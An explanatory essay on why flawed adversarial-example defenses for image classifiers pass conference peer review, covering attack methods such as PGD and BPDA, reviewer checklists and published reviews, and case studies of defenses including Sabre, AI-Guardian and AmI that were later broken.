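# How flawed adversarial defense papers pass peer review, and how they are corrected afterwards

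## Adversarial defenses and how conferences review them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph that the model originally labels correctly. An attacker adjusts the colour values by amounts too small to change what the picture shows, and the model gives it a different label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such changes can often reduce the accuracy of a model that outperforms humans on ordinary inputs to that of random guessing.

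A defense is a training method, added component or detector meant to make a model withstand adversarial examples. Few have lasted, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing one quickly turn out to be wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defenses that had passed peer review at three leading machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). They showed that all thirteen were much less robust than their papers claimed. These papers passed review partly because robustness claims are unusually hard to test and partly because of what conferences ask of reviewers.

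### The claim and the test

Nobody can make a model correct on every conceivable input, so a defense paper has to specify a threat model: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and how far the attacker may change an input. The field follows cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters ("white-box" access), because a defender cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied were claimed to hold under that assumption.

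For images, a common limit on the changes is the max-norm bound. Scale every pixel value so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The max-norm distance between the original image x and the changed image x′ is the largest change to any single pixel:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|

The paper's robustness claim applies as long as this distance is at most some small number ε. The attacker may change every pixel at once, raising some and lowering others, as long as each changes by at most ε and stays between 0 and 1.

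Take an invented image of only three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), with ε = 0.03. The first pixel may then lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.53, the second from 0.37 to 0.43, the third from 0.57 to 0.63. Suppose the model computes a score

s = 4x₁ − 5x₂ + x₃ − 0.5

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it isn't. The original scores 0.1, so the answer is "cat", and let's say that is correct. Now brighten all three pixels by 0.03. The score changes by 0.12 − 0.15 + 0.03, which is nothing at all, and darkening them all does nothing either. A tester who tried only changes of brightness would conclude that the model withstands whatever the attacker does. But lower the first and third pixels by 0.03 and raise the second by 0.03, and the score falls to −0.2. The model answers "dog". The adversarial example was there all along, inside the bound, and the test went round it.

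The claim covers every allowed change, but an experiment tries only some of them. With three pixels, one can check all eight corners of the box. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its box has 2 to the power 3,072 corners, a number with 925 digits, and even checking them all wouldn't settle the matter for a real neural network. Random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker, however, searches for that failure deliberately. The researchers therefore call robustness a "negative goal". Authors need to show that no attack works, but without a mathematical proof they can report only that the attacks they tried failed.

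Defense papers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because adding a stronger attack to the test can lower it but never raise it.

Critics must also keep to the threat model. Fooling the model by changing pixels by more than ε reveals something useful about it, but Carlini and colleagues insist that this does not break the defense, because the paper never claimed to resist such changes. They also concede that bounds of this kind are a poor match for real attackers, who have no particular reason to respect them. They still support using the bounds because they are exact enough to test against, and because a model that fails under such a small bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

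### Searching for the worst change

Attackers seldom guess. Most of them follow the gradient. They choose a loss function L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer on the image x gets further from the correct label y, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the loss grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this into a loop. Under a max-norm bound, each round computes

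xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Here ∇L is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves per step, and Proj returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. The attack normally starts from a random point within the bound and may run for a thousand steps. On the three-pixel image, starting from the original with α = 0.01, the score drops to 0 after one step, −0.1 after two and −0.2 after three, where it stays because the clipping undoes every further step.

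A defense might now round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before the image reaches the model. At almost any pixel value, a tiny change leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero, and PGD starting from the original image never moves. The experiment counts this as a success for the defense, even though the image (0.48, 0.42, 0.58) lies within the bound, is unchanged by the rounding, and scores −0.1.

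This is called gradient masking. The defense hides the direction an attack would follow, so attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Published defenses mask gradients in more elaborate ways. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so small changes to the input switch different units on and off and the predictions change abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as masking gradients on purpose.

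To get past masking, an attacker needs an adaptive attack, which is designed against the specific defense being tested. The standard tool for rounding and similar defenses is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass produces the model's answer, and the backward pass calculates how much each pixel contributed to it. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, including the rounding. In the backward pass, it replaces the component that masks the gradient with a smooth function that behaves roughly the same way. For rounding, this function can return its input unchanged, because a rounded pixel is close to the original. This restores the missing gradient, and in the example PGD reaches (0.48, 0.42, 0.58) in two steps.

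Other defenses require other changes to the attack. If the model contains a random component, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the gradients are too erratic to use, an attack that relies only on the model's outputs may work better. Tramèr and colleagues also found evaluations whose loss function tracked attack success so poorly that even maximizing it perfectly might not have produced an adversarial example. Identifying which of these problems is present takes practice, and authors have tended to make mistakes at this step. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet they still broke all thirteen defenses they examined. Although the tools for a proper test already existed, many authors had reused an adaptive attack that broke someone else's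 defense without considering how to modify it for their own.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of standard attacks that researchers can run in the same way on any defense. This makes papers easier to compare and gives authors less room to choose a weak attack. But a fixed set isn't designed with a new defense in mind. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defense, cannot be automated, and report that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied. A low score under AutoAttack is therefore evidence that a defense is weak, but a defense with a high score may still fail against an adaptive attack.

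### Why a bug flatters the defense

In most machine-learning experiments, a programming mistake makes the results worse, so researchers look for the cause. When they evaluate a defense, they have an incentive not to look, because a failed attack counts as a good result, and an attack can fail for many reasons.

Suppose the PGD code for the three-pixel model has a sign error, so that each step lowers the loss. The score climbs from 0.1 to 0.4, the model ends up further from a mistake than before, and the log records a failed attack. On a larger scale, suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without an attack, and an adversarial example exists within the bound for 600 of those 900. An attack that finds all 600 gives a robust accuracy of 30%, while a buggy attack that finds only 200 gives 70% for the same model. Too few steps or a badly chosen step size can also inflate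 robust accuracy, even if the code has no bug.

A flawed defense paper doesn't require dishonesty. Carlini and colleagues warn that after months of work on a defense, it is easy to assume that it holds, especially once the first attacks have failed, and that this is when authors must try as hard as they can to defeat it. They wrote their checklist of common evaluation errors for reviewers as well as authors. But reviewers start from a worse position because they work from the reported results, and a table showing 70% accuracy under attack looks the same whether the defense is sound or the attack was broken.

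### From submission to decision

The big machine-learning conferences review papers in much the same way. Authors submit an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline. The organisers assign reviewers, partly based on which papers the reviewers bid to read. Each reviewer writes an assessment and scores the paper, and the authors respond in a rebuttal. The reviewers then discuss the paper privately with the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. More senior organisers settle the hard cases.

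Conference review moves quickly. ICLR 2027 scheduled twelve weeks between the submission deadline on September 16, 2026 and the decisions on December 9, with reviews released on October 29. According to the ICLR 2026 reviewer guide, reviewers in the previous round had about three weeks to write their reviews, often for several papers at once.

Conferences' instructions to reviewers cover these problems in general terms. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asks whether the paper supports its claims, including whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous. NeurIPS, in its 2026 guidelines, asks whether the work is technically sound, whether the methods are appropriate, and whether the authors have been careful and honest about both strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer with attack expertise, meaning the practical ability to design an adaptive attack and to tell a failed attack from a robust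 model, could raise every problem described above under those questions, but a reviewer without it can answer them all in good faith and miss the problems.

The published rules don't require anyone to run the code either. An earlier version of the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) encourages authors to upload their code to help reviewers assess the work. The current version tells reviewers that they need not read supplementary material, and the advice it adds about code concerns safety. It tells reviewers who choose to run code to use an isolated machine, since nobody has vetted the files. ICLR encourages reviewers to look at supplementary material, including code, but does not require it. On the NeurIPS review form's five-point confidence scale, a 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Area chairs are warned not to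 rely on this score, which "may be more a measure of personality".

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer-security conference that also publishes work on attacks and defenses, comes closest to an independent check, but only after the acceptance decision. Under its 2027 rules, it invites authors to submit the code and data for accepted papers to a separate committee. At least two members examine each submission, and for the most demanding of three badges the committee must rerun the experiments and obtain results that support the paper's main claims. The check is optional, and rerunning the experiments does not show whether the attack used to test a defense was strong enough, because a weak attack will produce the same misleadingly good result again.

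A reviewer who doubts a defense can ask for more evidence, but has to know which attack to ask for. ICLR lets reviewers request additional experiments of limited scope, and authors may upload revised versions until the public discussion closes. NeurIPS allows new results in the rebuttal but no revised paper, and bases its decision on the original submission. S&P allows a rebuttal for papers that reach the second round, but authors may add new material only if the reviewers have asked for it, according to the IEEE S&P 2027 call for papers.

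The three conferences differ most in how much of the review process they make public. ICLR is the most open. It runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that several machine-learning conferences use, and makes the anonymous reviews public as soon as the authors receive them. Anyone with an account can join the discussion phase, which lasts two weeks for the 2027 conference. Reviewers stay anonymous, but outsiders must sign their comments with their own names. The reviews and comments stay online even if ICLR rejects the paper, and papers withdrawn after the deadline also remain visible.

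NeurIPS also uses OpenReview but publishes reviews later and for fewer papers. After decisions are out, it publishes the reviews, the area chair's summary and the discussion with the authors for accepted papers. It does the same for rejected papers only if the authors opt in within two weeks. Researchers can therefore read what reviewers wrote about a broken defense that was accepted, but they will find few records of flawed defenses that reviewers stopped. This makes it hard to judge from NeurIPS records how often review works.

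S&P treats submissions as confidential, and its call for papers does not provide for publishing individual reviews or for comments from outsiders. Each accepted paper includes a statement of fewer than 500 words that gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any concerns that remain. Neither of the other two conferences prints such concerns in the paper. Authors may print a reply of the same length. If they deal with a concern while preparing the final version, a shepherd (a committee member who oversees the revisions) deletes it from the statement, and readers of the printed paper cannot tell that anyone raised it.

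## Signs of a flawed evaluation that a reviewer can see in the paper

A reviewer can spot some robustness figures that no model could achieve without needing any code. The clearest case arises when the attacker's budget ε, the limit on how much each pixel's value may change, reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The grey-image bound

Take any picture and set every pixel to 0.5. Black pixels rise by 0.5, white pixels fall by 0.5, and all the others move less. If x is the original and g the solid grey image, then

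‖g − x‖∞ = maxⱼ |0.5 − xⱼ| ≤ 0.5

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same grey picture. The model then gives every image the same label, which is correct only for images from that class, so accuracy can't exceed the largest class's share of the test set. With ten classes of equal size, that limit is 10%.

The classes in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which many defense papers report results, are not quite equal. Its test set has 10,000 images, and the most common digit, 1, accounts for 1,135 of them, so the exact ceiling on the full test set is 11.35%. Randomness in the model doesn't lift it. If the model answers "k" to the grey image with probability qₖ, and digit k makes up a share pₖ of the test set, the expected accuracy is

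q₀p₀ + q₁p₁ + … + q₉p₉

This is a weighted average of the ten shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A more damaging attack than the grey image would only lower the figure further.

The argument applies only to models that must classify every input. A defense that is allowed to reject suspicious inputs could reject the grey image and count that as a success. The argument also doesn't work for budgets below 0.5. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, an attacker can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3 and darken a white one only to 0.7, and people can often still read the digit. The grey image therefore can't be used to refute a claim of 95% accuracy at 0.3, though the claim may well be wrong.

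Carlini and colleagues published the bound in their 2019 guide to evaluating defenses, together with a similar one for Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). A typical MNIST image is less than 9 away, by that measure, from some image with a different label. An attacker who is allowed larger changes can replace one digit with another, so a paper that claims robustness beyond 9 contains a mistake.

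### Impossible figures in Sabre

Five years after the guide appeared, IEEE S&P 2024 included *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024), a defense whose reported accuracy was far above the ceiling. *Sabre* tries to clean each image by filtering out some of its frequencies and then using a neural network to reconstruct the image from what remains.

In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that the Sabre paper claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5. He took that number from a plot that compares Sabre with an undefended model and with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. His technical paper on the same defense, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), reports significant flaws in the evaluation that point to gradient masking.

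On the full test set, 60% accuracy means 6,000 correct answers, while the grey image would have left at most 1,135. The paper's attack therefore failed on at least 4,865 images where the grey image would have succeeded. This proves that the attack was failing badly at a budget of 0.5. If the paper used the same attack at smaller budgets, those results lose their value as evidence too, although this does not prove that Sabre was weak at those budgets.

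Sabre's figures contained a second impossibility. Carlini reports that in one test the model was correct on 83% of images without an attack and on 94% under attack. Accuracy under the best attack can never exceed accuracy without one, because leaving an image unchanged is within any attack budget. For these figures to be right, the attack must have turned wrong answers into right ones on at least about 11 of every 100 images.

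When a paper reports higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, a reviewer should first rule out an innocent explanation. Some researchers attack only the images that the model already classified correctly, and report robust accuracy as a share of those images. If Sabre did this, its 94% robust accuracy would be 94% of the 83% classified correctly, or about 78% of the whole test set, and the table would merely have a confusing label. But according to Carlini, the explanation given for Sabre was instead that the defense had removed noise from the inputs and so improved accuracy. That could explain the higher number, but the number still doesn't measure robustness because, as Carlini replied, leaving every image unchanged would have resulted in lower accuracy than the paper's attack did.

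### A budget larger than the scale

The previous year's conference had included *AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023), which deliberately plants a backdoor in a model to counter adversarial examples. A backdoor is a response trained into a model that is set off by a particular pattern, called the trigger. Zhu, Zhang and Chen reported that their defense cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 0.9%.

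One of the AI-Guardian plots shows attack success against the size of the change to the image. At a budget of 2.5, the attacker succeeds about 30% of the time. Carlini reads the axis as a max-norm distance on pixels that run from 0 to 1. On that reading, no pixel can change by more than 1, so the axis should have stopped there. A budget of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other, so attack success must be 100% unless the model gives every image the same label. If the axis used some other unit, a reviewer could have asked which.

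According to another figure in the paper, an attacker who can set the central 90% of the pixels to any value still can't fool the model. An MNIST image has 784 pixels (28 by 28), and the outermost ring contains 108 of them, or about 14%, so this attacker controls everything inside that ring and part of the ring as well. Almost every digit lies wholly within that area. The attacker can erase a 7 and write a 0, and a model that still classifies the image as a 7 would have to be relying on the unchanged pixels at the edge.

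A reader with no experience attacking models can find any of these errors by taking the threat model literally and asking what the most obvious change it permits would do.

### What the 2019 checklist adds

Reviewers rarely find impossible figures in a paper. Carlini and colleagues listed many subtler signs, and they included each one because they knew of several broken evaluations in which checking for it would have exposed the flaw.

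Several checks compare one attack with another. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can do everything that a budget of 0.1 permits, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows. If it does, the attack at the larger budget has missed adversarial examples that the attack at the smaller one found. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one. With no limit on the change to the input, an attack should succeed every time, and the guide recommends extending plots until it does, because a shorter axis can hide an attack that never reaches 100% success.

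Attacks that use a model's gradients should also do at least as well as attacks that use only its outputs, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients. When the outputs-only attack finds more adversarial examples, the likely cause is gradient masking. The guide recommends running at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only the final label. It also suggests trying random noise, which is slow and crude but unaffected by gradient masking. If random noise succeeds where PGD fails, the PGD attack is not working properly.

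A reviewer needs more knowledge of the field to judge whether the attack ran for long enough. On the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the common perturbation limit of 8/255, gradient attacks should converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, according to the guide, though it mentions a case that needed a million. A reviewer should therefore look more closely at a test that stops after 20 steps, although a careful researcher can make a short attack work. The guide recommends doubling the number of steps and checking whether accuracy falls further. If a paper reports this test, or plots attack success against the number of steps, the reviewer can see whether the attack ran for long enough. There is seldom a good reason to use fewer steps, since an attacker who can run 100 can nearly always run 1,000.

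A long list of attacks can also make an evaluation look more thorough than it is. PGD is nearly the same attack as the Basic Iterative Method apart from its random starting point, so a table with both contains little more evidence than a table with one. Listing results only by attack overstates robustness when the attacks succeed on different images. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, one attack fools it on 300 of them, and a second attack fools it on a different 300. Each row of the table shows 70% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image reduces it to 40%. The guide recommends reporting this lower figure.

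Other items concern whether the attack works at all. If authors remove the defense and attack the bare model, the attack should succeed easily. If it doesn't, the attack is broken, and its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defense works. If the defense has a random component, authors can also test the attack with the randomness fixed at one value. A paper that contradicts earlier results should explain the difference and include the attacks that defeated similar defenses. Carlini and colleagues found that existing attacks, unmodified, had defeated a large number of defenses.

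The guide strongly warns against using it as a pass mark, because its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known in 2019, did not satisfy them all. A missing experiment is therefore a reason to ask the authors for it in the rebuttal period. But no answer from them could make an accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.5 correct.

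Readers can easily mistake a warning sign for an achievement. An unsigned, undated "AI review" of Diallo and Patras's presentation, on a website that covers conference talks, praises Sabre for "effectively closing the benign-robust accuracy gap", the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. A reader using the checklist would have taken the missing gap as a reason to look harder at the attack.

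### Flaws that only an attack exposes

If Sabre had reported less spectacular numbers, readers would have had much less evidence that its evaluation was flawed. For example, a hypothetical paper might test its defense with a weak attack that finds only a third of the adversarial examples that exist at budgets up to 0.3.

| Budget | Accuracy in the paper | Accuracy under the best possible attack |
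|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A reviewer sees only the first two columns, which look fine. Accuracy starts at its ordinary level, falls with every increase in the budget, stays within the grey-image bound and ends at zero. But at a budget of 0.3, which the paper would probably advertise, the authors report 60% accuracy when the true figure is zero. Finding this error requires building a better attack.

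The flaw in Sabre's evaluation was hidden in its code. Carlini shows that one line of the original code wrapped Sabre's image-cleaning step in BPDA, a technique that replaces a component whose gradient is useless with a smooth approximation. When he removed the wrapper and let the attack use the component's own gradient, accuracy fell to 0%. BPDA is the standard remedy for gradient masking, so a reviewer who learned that the attack used it would, if anything, have been reassured. The authors then revised the code, and Carlini broke the revisions too.

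BPDA helps only if its stand-in for a component gives a better direction than the component's own gradient. Otherwise it can weaken the attack, as the three-pixel model from the previous section shows. Suppose a defense first turns each image into its negative, replacing every pixel value x with 1 − x, and the model works on negatives. This step already has a useful gradient. If an attacker applies BPDA anyway and assumes that the step returns roughly what it receives, the direction for every pixel is backwards. PGD then raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4 when it should lower it to −0.2. Sabre's cleaning step doesn't invert images, and the error there was less extreme, but the same condition applies.

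The Sabre paper had also reported results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of standard attacks. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the set as two versions of PGD, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack. All of these except Square Attack follow gradients. If those three attacks get their gradients from the same faulty code, they can all fail for the same reason, so three failures are no better evidence than one.

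A defense with a random component may also make Square Attack fail, even though that attack uses only the model's outputs and so should be the exception. The 2019 guide lists randomized models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail, and Sabre's code has a setting for randomness.

AI-Guardian had a different kind of weakness, which also took an attacker to find. The defense depends on keeping its trigger secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defense only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. Zhu and colleagues listed the need to protect the trigger as a limitation, and reported that existing methods for detecting backdoors and for reconstructing hidden information from a model had failed to recover it. A careful reviewer can see that those methods were not built for AI-Guardian and can ask for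 one that is, but can't tell from the paper whether such a method would work.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, concluded that the defense AI-Guardian was no more robust than an undefended model. According to IT World Canada, the attack code identified the mask on which the defense relied, and AI-Guardian's robustness fell from 98% to 8%. Carlini decided which attacks to write, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all the code from his instructions, at times faster than he could have, even when the instructions were ambiguous.

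## What reviewers wrote about three defenses that were later broken

NeurIPS has published its reviews of three accepted defenses that other researchers later broke: *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) and *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Each paper had three reviewers, and review failed in a different way each time. No reviewer of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* asked what would happen if an attacker knew about the defense. Two reviewers of *A New Defense* raised that problem, but the conference accepted the paper with no published sign that the problem had been solved. A reviewer of *Error Correcting Output Codes* asked for a test against a stronger attack. The authors ran one, and its results, which were badly wrong, persuaded two reviewers to raise their scores.

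This section covers only defenses that were later broken, so it can't show how often reviewers miss a flawed defense. Reviewers may have written similar comments about defenses that held up. NeurIPS also did not publish the scores or the private discussion with the area chair, which may have settled doubts that the published comments leave open.

### Nobody asked about an attacker who knew the defense

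In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma, Liu and Zhang proposed AmI, a defense for a network that recognises faces. They assumed that a sound network identifies people by features humans can also see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and that adversarial examples work through features that mean nothing to humans. They searched for neurons (the network's individual units) tied to a single facial feature, so that a neuron's output changed whenever the feature changed and otherwise stayed the same. They then made a second version of the network that strengthened the outputs of these neurons and weakened those of the others. AmI gives every photograph to both versions and rejects it if the two identify different people.

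In the reviews that NeurIPS published, no reviewer asked for a threat model or an adaptive attack. Reviewer 1 liked the idea and mainly wondered whether it would carry over to other tasks, where the useful features are less obvious than eyes and noses. The reviewer also asked for a test of the detector's "robustness", but meant robustness to a different choice of features, such as dividing the face more coarsely or more finely. Reviewer 1's other questions were whether different photographs produced the same neurons, and why only ten photographs had been used to find them.

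Reviewer 2 understood the method best and explained it at length. The features in the paper sit in separate parts of the face, so this reviewer asked what would happen with a beard and glasses, which overlap with other features. They worried about the manual labour involved and asked the authors to release their code. They were impressed that AmI caught more adversarial examples than feature squeezing, an earlier detector, with fewer false alarms. Near the end, Reviewer 2 asked why strengthening the chosen neurons without weakening the others had not worked at all against two of the attacks in the paper, since only the ratio between the two groups ought to matter. Reviewer 2 listed this question under details, though none of the three reviewers came closer to asking why an attack succeeds or fails.

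Reviewer 3 said they were not an expert on adversarial methods and had lowered their confidence score for that reason. Most of their review is about wording. They asked the authors to stop writing "causality" when they meant a logical equivalence, and to drop or explain the phrase "gut feeling". The authors agreed to these changes in the rebuttal, and Reviewer 3 kept the original score. The published comments show no other effect of the rebuttal.

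Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) has a one-word abstract: "No." The conference had made AmI a spotlight paper, a distinction he says went to the top 3% of submissions. The AmI paper contained no threat model, so Carlini had to find out what the defense claimed before he could test it. Its authors told him they had meant a max-norm limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

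To attack AmI, he picked a wrong name at random and used only the original network to make an adversarial example that the network assigned to that name with high confidence. He then checked whether the second version made the same mistake. If it didn't, AmI would have rejected the image, so he started again. This worked on every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected 0% of the finished adversarial examples, although it rejected 9.9% of ordinary photographs.

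A detector can stop most individual attempts and still be useless. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of getting past AmI. A median of 25 attempts then means that

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.5

which puts p at about 2.7%. On that assumption, AmI turns away roughly 97 of every 100 attempts, and an evaluation that counted single attempts would report an excellent detection rate. But an attacker who has both versions of the network can run them privately and submit only the image that passes.

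Carlini limits his claim to attacks that aim for any wrong answer. He doesn't show that an attacker could pass as a particular person, which may matter more to the owner of a face-recognition system. He also calls his attack inefficient and expects that one designed against AmI would do better. He ignored the defense partly to show how easy it was to beat and partly, he admits, because he didn't want to use the software framework it was written in.

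The 2019 checklist came out after the conference, so the reviewers didn't have it. But Carlini notes that the same approach had already worked well against earlier detectors, and he cites a 2017 paper in which he and Wagner bypassed ten of them. He concludes by asking readers, reviewers and authors to consider why the attacks in a paper might have failed before they believe its results. For AmI, it would have been enough to ask what stops an attacker from trying again until both versions agree. A reviewer asked almost exactly that about another detector the following year.

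### Two reviewers raised the right doubts

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, took attackers who know the defense far more seriously. They acknowledged that such attackers had bypassed almost all earlier detectors, and they combined two tests that they expected most adversarial examples to fail. One adds random noise to the image and measures how much the model's answer changes:

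Δ = ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₁

Here h(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, δ is the noise, and the double bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the sizes of the changes. If the probabilities of three labels go from (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.86, 0.09, 0.05), then Δ is 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.08. The detector rejects the image if Δ is too large.

The other test counts how many gradient steps it takes to change the model's label, and rejects the image if it takes too many. It relies on the fact that natural images resist random noise but still lie close to a decision boundary, the line at which the model switches from one label to another. An adversarial example that has only just crossed a boundary tends to fail the noise test. If the attacker pushes it further across, it resists noise, but its label then takes too many steps to change. Yu and colleagues called this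 a fundamental trade-off for the attacker. They reported that on ImageNet, with the detector set to reject 20% of ordinary images, it still caught 49% of adversarial examples under the strongest attack they tried, while earlier detectors caught none under the same conditions.

To attack their own detector, the authors had to fool the model and pass both tests at once. Tramèr and colleagues describe the loss function they used as a sum of four terms:

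L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

L₁ is meant to change the model's label, and L₂ to keep the new label stable under noise. L₃ and L₄ are proxies for the step count, and they favour images whose label would change after one more gradient step. Computing them means taking that step inside the loss function, so an attacker who wants to follow their gradient has to differentiate through another gradient. Yu and colleagues approximated the resulting gradient with BPDA.

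In the reviews that NeurIPS published, Reviewer 1 objected that although the number of steps can't be differentiated, because it is a whole number, the third and fourth terms can be. Software can differentiate through a gradient, and researchers do so routinely. The reviewer wanted to see results with those terms differentiated as well.

A small example shows why the request made sense. Suppose the image is a single number x and the loss is x², whose gradient is 2x. A step of size 0.75 takes x = 1 to 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5, where the loss is 0.25. Starting from 1.1, the same step ends at −0.55, where the loss is 0.3025, so raising x raises the loss after the step. BPDA in its simplest form ignores the step and uses the gradient at −0.5, which is −1 and implies that raising x lowers the loss. The attack then moves x in the wrong direction, as it did with the negative images earlier. With a step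 smaller than 0.5 the two directions agree, so the example shows that BPDA could have misled the authors but doesn't prove that it did.

Tramèr and colleagues, like the authors, call L₃ and L₄ non-differentiable. But the formulas they print involve no counting or rounding, so Reviewer 1 appears to have been right.

Reviewer 1 asked for tests against more attacks, including some aimed at the detector, writing that it was clear "in this work and others" that a defense can do well against one attack and badly against another. The reviewer suggested the boundary attack, which uses only the model's final decisions and would be easy to adapt to a detector. Reviewer 1 also found the idea only slightly new and the results worse than those of adversarially trained models, but conceded that a detector and a classifier are hard to compare.

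Reviewer 2, who was more favourable, asked what would stop an attacker from treating the detector as a black box and producing adversarial images until one got through. They also asked whether natural images lie close to a boundary for every kind of classifier, and how long the detector takes to run. Reviewer 3 asked why the method treats images near a boundary as adversarial. The method's second test treats images far from a boundary as adversarial, so this reviewer seems to have misread the paper. The rest of that review is about grammar.

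None of the three reviewers added a note after the rebuttal, so it is unclear whether the answers satisfied them. The authors answered the complaint about novelty by insisting that adversarial examples can't have both properties at once, even under an adaptive attack. The meta-review, the area chair's explanation of the decision, is only three sentences long in the version NeurIPS published. In it, the area chair called the work "a good paper", found the comparison with earlier detectors reasonably extensive, and suggested discussing one more of them. The meta-review doesn't mention BPDA or the strength of the attacks, and the paper that Tramèr and colleagues later examined still relied on BPDA.

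### What the attack on the detector found

Tramèr and colleagues started from a discrepancy between two of the paper's attacks, which both used PGD but with different loss functions. Changing the loss function normally changes the success rate by only a few percentage points, but at a budget of 0.1, one attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other over 32%. Reviewer 1 had noticed that robustness varied between attacks and concluded that the paper needed more of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead suspected a fault in the attack and inspected the code.

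The authors' version of PGD used the gradient itself instead of its sign. When the model is confident, the gradient of the standard loss is often 0.00001 or smaller, so a step size of 0.01 moves a pixel by at most 0.0000001 at a time. If the gradient stayed that small, using up a budget of 0.1 would take at least a million steps, compared with ten when using the sign. The authors told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign on purpose, but the paper never defined its version of PGD.

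The detector counted steps using the same version of the attack, without the sign step. A high count was supposed to mean that the image lay far from a boundary, but a tiny gradient could also produce one. The missing sign therefore weakened both the detector and the attack meant to test it, and the critics thought the standard version would probably have made the defense stronger.

They didn't try to repair the loss function with its four terms. Nothing in it balanced the last three terms against one another, and they suspected that L₁ drowned out the rest. Instead they ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to obtain a high-confidence adversarial example x′, and mixed it with the original image x:

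xₐ = a·x′ + (1 − a)·x

At a = 0 this is the original, at a = 1 it is the adversarial example, and everything between stays within the budget because each pixel moves only part of the way to its adversarial value. They reasoned that this line often contains an image far enough across the boundary to withstand noise and close enough to pass the step count. They first tried 1,000 values of a for each image. That took several minutes and sometimes failed, because the right value could be below 0.0001. So they switched to a binary search. If the midpoint withstood noise but was too far from the boundary, they moved closer, and if it was too close, they moved farther away. If it failed both tests, they started again with a new adversarial example. Fourteen halvings reach values below 0.0001.

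This brought the model's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet. The detector caught none of the adversarial examples on either dataset. The trade-off that Yu and colleagues had described exists only if no image along the line passes both tests, but images that pass both turned out to be common.

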